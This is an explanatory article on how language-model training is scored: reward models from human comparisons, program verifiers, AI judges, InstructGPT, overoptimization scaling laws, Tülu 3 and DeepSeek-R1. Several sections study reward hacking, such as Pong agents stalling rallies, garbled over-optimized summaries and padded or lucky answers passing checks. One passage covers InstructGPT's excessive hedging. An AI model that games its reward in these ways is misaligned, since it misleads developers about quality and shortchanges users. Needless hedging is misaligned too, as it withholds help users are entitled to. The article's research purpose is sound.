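# From reward models to verifiers and AI judges: how AI training is scored, and why images and video still lack a reliable judge

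## How language models are trained and where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a computer model by scoring its outputs. A scorer gives each output a number called the reward, and training changes the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reinforcement learning after two earlier stages in which the model only learns to predict existing text. The scorer may be a neural network trained on people's preferences, a program that checks answers, or another AI model acting as judge. Pictures and video are harder to score than mathematics and code because a program mostly cannot check them, while it often can check mathematics and code.

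### Learning from existing text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages from a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, to make the token that came next in the passage a little more probable.

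Pretraining on a large enough body of text gives the model grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but not the habit of answering questions. The RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a note on what kind of calendar year 2009 was. Web pages often continue like that. A model that has been through the later stages of training gives the name and the dates in office, then stops.

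In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, and train the model to imitate the responses. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but on this new data. Developers also usually leave the user's words out of the calculation, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, so the model learns to write replies rather than prompts.

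*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) attributes the limits of training on demonstrations to the next-token objective itself. The objective doesn't distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. A model is penalized as much for giving a low probability to a date the demonstrator wrote as for giving the same low probability to the demonstrator's choice between two synonyms. The objective also pushes the model to reproduce every demonstration, including the poor ones. Finally, the model learns to predict each word from text that a person wrote, but in use it predicts from its own output, including its mistakes, so quality can drop as the text becomes less like the training data.

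The RLHF Book adds that imitation gives the model one specific response to copy, token by token, and never a response to avoid. In principle, scoring finished responses avoids most of these problems. The score can penalize an invented fact heavily and a synonym not at all, it applies to text the model wrote itself, and the model can also learn from bad responses.

### The reinforcement learning loop

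Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do next. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop with three steps: sample responses to a prompt from the policy, assign each response a single number, and adjust the policy's weights to favour the responses with higher numbers. The loop then repeats with the updated policy. Sampling means picking each token at random according to the policy's probabilities, so one prompt can yield many different responses.

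The reward can come from anything that turns a response into a number. The training procedure does not need to be able to differentiate the scoring method, that is, trace the number back mathematically to the individual weights, so developers can swap one kind of scorer for another without changing the rest of the training loop.

The loop can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces at least occasionally. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a policy that never answers correctly gets 0 on every sample, so the rewards give no basis for preferring one sample over another. Clay and colleagues found that accurate partial credit can solve this problem, because it lets the policy approach the target gradually.

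The usual objective has two terms:

**average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)**

The average is taken over the prompts in the training set and the responses that the policy samples for them. The other term is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken after supervised fine-tuning. To estimate the divergence, the training program samples many responses from the policy, subtracts each one's log probability under the reference from its log probability under the policy, and averages the differences. This average is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

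The coefficient β controls the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to produce a certain response, the log ratio is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. With β at 0.05, the penalty subtracts about 0.115 from that response's reward.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the scorer was trained on, where its scores can be relied on. In the ideal solution, which Lambert gives in *Lecture 10*, each response's probability under the reference is multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1 and 0, the better one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and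 about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward.

Many current recipes leave the penalty out. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a language model for coding and agent work, describes removing it to speed up improvement, and Lambert lists Kimi K3, another recent model, as trained without one. Lambert's explanation is that rewards from a checking program are much harder to over-optimize than rewards from a learned model, so the penalty is less needed. Several newer methods instead limit the gap between the policy and the slightly different version of it that generated the samples.

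### Measuring an answer against its group

A raw reward is hard to interpret because a score of 0.7 might be excellent on a difficult prompt and poor on an easy one. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much a response's reward exceeds the policy's average reward on that prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect.

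*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which estimates the expected reward from the samples. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so a clumsy step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

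If only one of the four answers is correct, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. If all four are right or all four are wrong, their rewards are identical and the group contributes nothing to learning. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes such groups from its analysis of GRPO.

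Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward, which matters a lot when the scorer is fallible. If the rewards above were 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the advantages would still be +1, −1, −1 and +1. When a scorer overrates every answer by the same amount, subtracting the mean removes the error. But a tiny and possibly meaningless preference within the group pushes the policy as hard as the difference between right and wrong. Some variants of GRPO drop the division, though Lambert points out that this weakens the signal from hard prompts where only a few samples succeed.

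Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, instead trains a separate value network to predict the reward, and compares each response's actual reward with that prediction. The value network is typically about as large as the policy.

### Three sources of reward

A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with its output layer replaced, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. It learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence" and pairs a response that explains how air scatters blue light more than other colours with one about light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the better response, and training adjusts the reward model to give that response the higher score. With enough pairs, it can score responses that no annotator has seen.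 Only the differences between its scores matter, because adding ten points to every score would not change any comparison. Reinforcement learning with such a reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's InstructGPT is its standard example.

A verifier is a program that checks a response against a known answer, a test or a rule. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The model being trained writes out its working and puts the final answer in an agreed format. The verifier extracts the answer, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Tone, clarity and length don't affect the reward unless the developers add separate terms for them. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which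 the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular.

A judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade or compare responses. If the policy can also produce images, the judge has to be a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. A judge is suitable for prompts such as "Explain the concept of opportunity cost in economics", which Lambert uses as an example of a question without a definitive correct answer. A developer might give the judge the question and the policy's response, and ask for a mark out of ten for accuracy and clarity. Alternatively, the developer can supply a rubric, a list of criteria such as "defines the cost as the value of the next best alternative" and "includes a concrete example". The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks into one reward. If the definition has a weight of 3 and the example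 a weight of 1, a response with a sound definition and no example earns 0.75.

Unlike with a reward model, a developer can change an AI judge's standards by rewriting its instructions, without collecting new comparisons. But the reward is only as good as the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this dependence as the trade-off for extending reinforcement learning beyond tasks with checkable answers. Its title uses "verifier" loosely, to include AI judges.

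A reward's form doesn't show where it came from. In the training behind *GLM-5*, judge models and other evaluation systems all returned pass-or-fail rewards, so a reward of 1 could be a judge model's opinion.

### Ground truth and reward hacking

Ground truth is a correct answer or outcome that doesn't depend on any judge's opinion. For example, the primes below 20 add up to 77. Verification also works for some tasks that have no single right answer. Lambert recalls that RLVR was nearly named after ground truth, and uses a program that computes Fibonacci numbers to explain how the two differ. There are many correct ways to write the program, but a test that checks whether the tenth number is 55 can expose a faulty one.

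Some tasks involving pictures also have ground truth. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) mentions reading the text in an image and counting objects, and adds that verifiable rewards are useful only where a ground truth exists. Both tasks concern an existing picture. A request to paint a harbour at dusk has no correct answer to check the result against, although a program could still count the boats if the prompt specified three.

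Whatever its source, the reward stands in for something developers care about but cannot compute directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this substitute the proxy reward and what it stands for the true objective. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. The paper connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Early in training, the proxy reward and real quality tend to rise together. Harder optimization then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs that were scarce in the scorer's training, where a high score may no longer indicate quality.

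Some definitions of reward hacking are stricter than others. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts only behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) requires only that the policy exploit a gap or quirk in the measurement instead of improving the intended outcome. The wider definition is more useful here, since a policy that learns to add confident headings to every answer may leave the substance unchanged. The true reward is also hard to measure. In the experiments of *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, a small model, GPT-5-mini, supplied the proxy reward, and the estimate of the true reward also came from AI judges, including the larger GPT-5.

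Each source of reward has different weaknesses. According to Wang and colleagues, a policy trained on human preferences can pick up an authoritative tone or neat formatting that annotators happened to favour, and a policy trained against an AI judge can exploit that judge's blind spots. Verifiers are less vulnerable to flattery but check very little. In *Reward Modeling for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2026) give the example of a response that solves x + y = 10 and 2x + y = 12 by merely subtracting 10 from 12, getting 2, and noticing that 2 and 8 make 10. The answer, x = 2 and y = 8, is correct, so a verifier that checks only the answer gives the response a reward of 1, the same as a proper derivation.

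## InstructGPT: a reward model learned from human comparisons

InstructGPT was a family of language models that OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3, its large pretrained model from 2020, on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described three steps: supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, training a reward model on people's rankings of outputs, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. The models are long obsolete, but recipes published in 2026 still use versions of all three steps.

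### Precursors in games and summaries

OpenAI took the idea from two earlier projects. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without showing them the real reward. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took about three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. With 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips without anyone writing a formula for a good one. The team asked for comparisons because people were much more consistent at comparing clips than at giving absolute scores.

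The same paper contains an early case of reward hacking. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the network captured only part of the goal, because the agent later behaved in ways that no one had compared. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Collecting new comparisons throughout training worked better.

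In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models that summarised Reddit posts. Labellers compared pairs of summaries, and the released dataset contains almost 65,000 of these comparisons. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

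### The labellers and the prompts

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. To screen candidates, the researchers checked how often each one agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better, and graded the candidate's answers to sensitive prompts. They also asked which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. Of the 19 labellers who later answered an anonymous survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

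Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website. About 96% were in English, and nearly half asked for writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Labellers had to write the prompts for the first InstructGPT model because GPT-3's customers seldom phrased their requests as instructions.

| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
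| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | mostly labellers | a model answer |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | mostly customers | a ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | customers | nothing |

The last row shows why OpenAI used a reward model. The reinforcement learning stage ran for 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one response. The reward model scored every response, so no one had to read them.

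When labellers were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from different priorities than the ones OpenAI used to judge the result.

### From rankings to a score

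Ranking several outputs at once is an efficient way to get comparisons, because a ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted in one pass, fitting the training examples closely but doing worse on new ones. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved this and also saved computation, because the network had to run only once per output.

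OpenAI used one reward model, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, to score policies of every size. It also tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters, but its training was less stable and using it would have required far more compute during reinforcement learning.

To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule that connects two scores with a choice between two responses. The standard rule, as Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strengths are written as exponentials of the scores r, the rule becomes:

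**P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))**

If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0, it predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), which is about 73%. A score difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

Training then makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

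**loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)**

The loss in the example is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the labeller chose A, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the labeller chose B. A more surprising choice also produces a larger correction to the score difference. The correction is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice, which is 0.27 if the choice was A and 0.73 if it was B. A pair that the model already predicts correctly with near certainty has almost no effect.

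Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two scores grows, but people sometimes pick the wrong clip even when the answer is obvious. So they assumed that 10% of answers were random, which limits the predicted probability of any choice to 95%. The InstructGPT loss doesn't include this correction.

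### Training against the score

OpenAI trained the policy with PPO, whose value network started as a copy of the reward model. It included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 to reduce over-optimization of the reward model.

The first models trained this way got worse at some things GPT-3 could already do. Their scores fell on public tests of reading comprehension and of translation from French to English. The researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax", and they reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. For every episode, the policy also trained on eight passages from GPT-3's original data. The full objective was:

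**average (reward − β × log ratio) + γ × average log probability of pretraining text**

The log ratio in the KL penalty compares the policy with the supervised model. The weight of the pretraining term, γ, was 27.8. Adding this term reduced the performance losses on every test, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two of the reading tests. Increasing the KL penalty instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored scores on those two reading tests.

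### Results

The best-known result is that labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given examples of good answers in its prompt. On tasks where the answer should only use information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. Reinforcement learning on the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

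These comparisons measured what the labellers liked, and mostly the same labellers had supplied the training data. OpenAI therefore hired a second group who had produced none of it, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. That rules out a model fitted only to the quirks of 40 individuals, but it is weak evidence about users in general because the new group came from the same vendors.

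Other results were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but the advantage disappeared without that request. When a prompt asked for toxicity, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It also showed no improvement on tests for social bias.

InstructGPT also hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest model replied that "there is no way to accurately predict what will happen" and went on to discuss the weight of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect their own instructions were partly to blame. They had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, so labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to score such answers highly.

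### How far disagreement limits the reward model

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group, who produced none of it, agreed on 77.3%. To test the reward model, the researchers split the labellers into five groups, trained on comparisons from four and tested on those from the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

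When people disagree, no model can predict all their choices, so the reward model's 72% accuracy should be compared with the best possible accuracy rather than with 100%. Suppose that for a given pair a share q of labellers prefers the more popular response. A reward model does best by always picking that response, which matches a randomly chosen labeller with probability q. Two random labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q is the same for every pair, 72.6% agreement means q is about 0.84, so the best possible accuracy is 84%. If labellers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy is only 72.6%. Any other pattern of disagreement gives a limit between these two. The reward model may therefore have been close to its limit or more than ten points below it, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

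Disagreement also affects the rewards. If 73% of labellers prefer A, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A scores 1.0 higher than B, whether the other 27% misread the question or have different tastes. If labellers split evenly because half want short answers and half want long ones, the two responses get the same score, as they would if no labeller had a preference. With a 60–40 split, the majority's choice earns the higher reward, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards it for every user. OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison, so it often could not tell which pairs were contested.

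Some of the disagreement is probably error that more labels per comparison would remove. In the summarization project, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, and 73% of the time on an ordinary set they had judged separately. Discussion can help people notice a missed detail, but it can also make them conform. Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one label for most comparisons so that they could label more of them. Doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

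Agreement was lowest when both summaries came from the same trained policy, at about 65%, compared with 80% or more when one summary was clearly weaker. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which mostly relies on comparing outputs from a single policy.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligns models to the preferences of a particular group, not to human values in general. The labellers followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and judged prompts from OpenAI's customers without knowing what the customers wanted the answers for. Many of those customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

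### Pushing the score too far

InstructGPT shows that a reward model that is right 72% of the time can still improve a policy. But optimizing too hard against a reward model can make the policy worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties. People liked the summaries more at first and then less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The most heavily optimized policy used nearly the same wording to summarize posts about a broken fridge, gymnastics, roommates and old scars. Its summary of the fridge post began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

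Measuring this effect carefully with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called them "gold" scores. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could easily score any response, they could track the gold score throughout optimization.

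They used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without training the policy. Both methods move the outputs away from the original policy's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these two curves:

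**Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)**

**Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)**

The score starts at zero for the original policy. The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. Both coefficients vary with the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. In the reinforcement learning formula, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. This formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

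Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it also predicted the results when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The proxy score kept rising even after the gold score had begun to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have missed the decline.

#### Why the true score falls

Noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score on its own. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random error, and the error varies as much as the gold score. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then favors positive errors as much as quality. The gold score would still rise, but only half as much as the proxy score.

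The gold score can fall only if its relation to the proxy score changes. Gao and colleagues think this happens because optimization produces responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better among the responses that the gold model compared, so the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen such very long answers in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup.

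#### What helped

With the policy and data held fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so the gold score peaked higher. For reinforcement learning, α barely depended on the proxy's size, so a larger reward model helped almost entirely by reducing over-optimization.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while collecting four times as many improved it substantially. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data.

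In a comparison of only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger policy did not over-optimize more. Both reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one started with a higher score and gained less.

In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the KL penalty. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending the training earlier would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty in InstructGPT limited how much the policy could exploit the reward model but did not make a given amount of optimization safer.

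Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs should work better, as it did for the Pong agents. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from two simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

#### More data, four years later

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled in the missing formula for data. They repeated the design with newer models, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The gain in gold score is roughly proportional to:

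**√min(log M, K)**

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. If K is much smaller than log M, the policy stops before it has learned all it could from the comparisons. If K is much larger, the extra divergence risks over-optimization. When M is the limit, adding comparisons helps slowly because of the logarithm. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

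The proof treats the problem as picking the best of many random draws. A policy with no information about the responses gets an average one. Each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons give information about at most 2M of them. The best of 2M draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 2M. Aouad and colleagues found that the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments and still fit when they added noise to the labels.

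Both studies measure how far a proxy reward model departs from the model that labelled its data, but they leave out the possibility that the labels differ from what people want. If human labellers prefer a confident wrong answer because it looks right, a reward model that matches their preferences perfectly will reward that answer. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the reward model match those preferences more closely.

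### What is still in use in 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the three-stage pipeline as the standard version of RLHF, but adds that companies rarely run it just once and instead keep updating the comparisons, reward models and test prompts. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most language model providers depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they do it.

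The human labellers are the part of InstructGPT's method that developers most often replace. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes an RLHF stage with no new human labels. Its reward is the score from Skywork-Reward-V2, a publicly available reward model with 8 billion parameters, minus a penalty that grows with response length. Length was already a known weakness of reward models in 2020. Other developers let an AI model make the comparisons. PPO has also become less common as developers adopt methods such as GRPO, and verifiers can score responses to questions with checkable answers.

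*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. DPO needs no reinforcement learning, so it takes less compute and is simpler to run. Some developers use it as a preparatory stage. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model that goes through DPO before reinforcement learning, partly to correct its tendency to invent sources when it should have used its search tools.

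Over-optimization occurs even when there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in DPO and related methods. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these curves well.

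## DeepSeek-R1 and Tülu 3: rewards from rules that check the answer

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a program checks each response. Tülu 3 is a family of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with its training data and code. Other researchers had already rewarded models for correct maths answers and working code. Tülu 3 made training with such rewards one stage in developing a general-purpose model.

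### The reward in Tülu 3

Each Tülu 3 model went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO before RLVR began. The RLVR stage kept the usual RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but put a checking function in place of the reward model:

**reward = 10 if the response is correct, 0 otherwise**

The researchers chose the value 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. They also gave a penalty of 10 to any response that reached the length limit before finishing.

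The training set had about 30,000 prompts of three kinds. For GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, the program extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the answer key. MATH contains harder problems, so the program uses a more flexible rule to find the answer. The third kind combines an ordinary instruction with a constraint from IFEval, a test of instruction following. Each type of constraint has its own checking function. If the prompt asks for at least 200 words, for example, the function counts them. A response with 200 useless words would pass, and the researchers found over-optimization on these prompts. They left rewards based on running code against tests for future work.

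The table gives test scores in per cent before and after RLVR for the three model sizes.

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |

These gains are modest and occur on the same kinds of problems the models trained on. The average across all the team's tests rose by only 0.4 points for the smallest model and 0.1 for the middle one, and both scored slightly lower on safety. The largest gain was 7.4 points on MATH, but part of it recovered what that model had lost in the previous stage, when DPO lowered its score from 63.4 to 59.9.

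Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's reward, but the verifier's reward worked better alone. It still did not prevent over-optimization. When they weakened the KL penalty, which let the policy move further from its starting point, average scores across all tests usually fell. Some of the small models reached 89.4% on GSM8K but got worse at other tasks.

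### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without demonstrations

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took RLVR much further with DeepSeek-R1, which it released in January 2025. It published a revised account in *Nature* that September, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without any supervised fine-tuning. They applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters.

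A fixed template told the model to reason first and then answer, with a pair of tags around each part. Two rules produced the reward:

**reward = accuracy reward + format reward**

For a maths problem, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could find it and compare it with the reference answer. For a programming problem, the system ran the model's code against test cases. The format reward checked that the reasoning was inside its tags. It had the same weight as the reward for correct answers, and neither depended on whether the reasoning made sense.

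The format reward matters mainly early in training. If each reward is worth 1, a wrong answer earns 1 with the tags and 0 without them, so the policy learns to use the tags. Once every response in a group has them, the format reward cancels out in GRPO, and only accuracy affects how the responses compare.

At each training step, the policy answered 32 questions 16 times each, producing about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. The team estimates that the computing for this run cost $202,000, not counting the pretraining of the base model.

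The main test was AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which makes them easy to check. R1-Zero's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The 77.9% figure is from the *Nature* version of the paper, but DeepSeek originally reported 71%.

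Some of the improvement came from doubling the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both accuracy and response length jumped.

R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, although the model was not rewarded for length. The team's revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that words associated with checking one's work, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000, close to when the length limit changed.

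The reward may not explain all of this, because the base model had already been trained on plenty of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The same preprint reports that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

Guo and colleagues used no neural reward model for these tasks because they had observed that policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model in response would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the training process.

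### How reward models came back in the full DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a response. It was also weak at writing and general questions. To make a usable product, DeepSeek trained the full R1 in four stages, starting again from the same base model:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero generated the raw material, the team kept responses with correct answers, and human annotators and a language model rewrote them in a more conversational style.
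2. Reinforcement learning with the rule-based rewards, plus a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a separate test on a smaller model, this language reward slightly lowered coding scores.
3. More supervised fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples. These included filtered reasoning from the previous stage's model and material on writing and other general tasks.
4. Reinforcement learning with verifiers for reasoning problems and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

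DeepSeek had no verifier for nearly half of the prompts in its reinforcement learning data, which were general requests such as creative writing, editing and role-play. To score helpfulness, the team trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the better response in each pair by comparing them four times with the order shuffled. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing responses to avoid the common bias towards length. They trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

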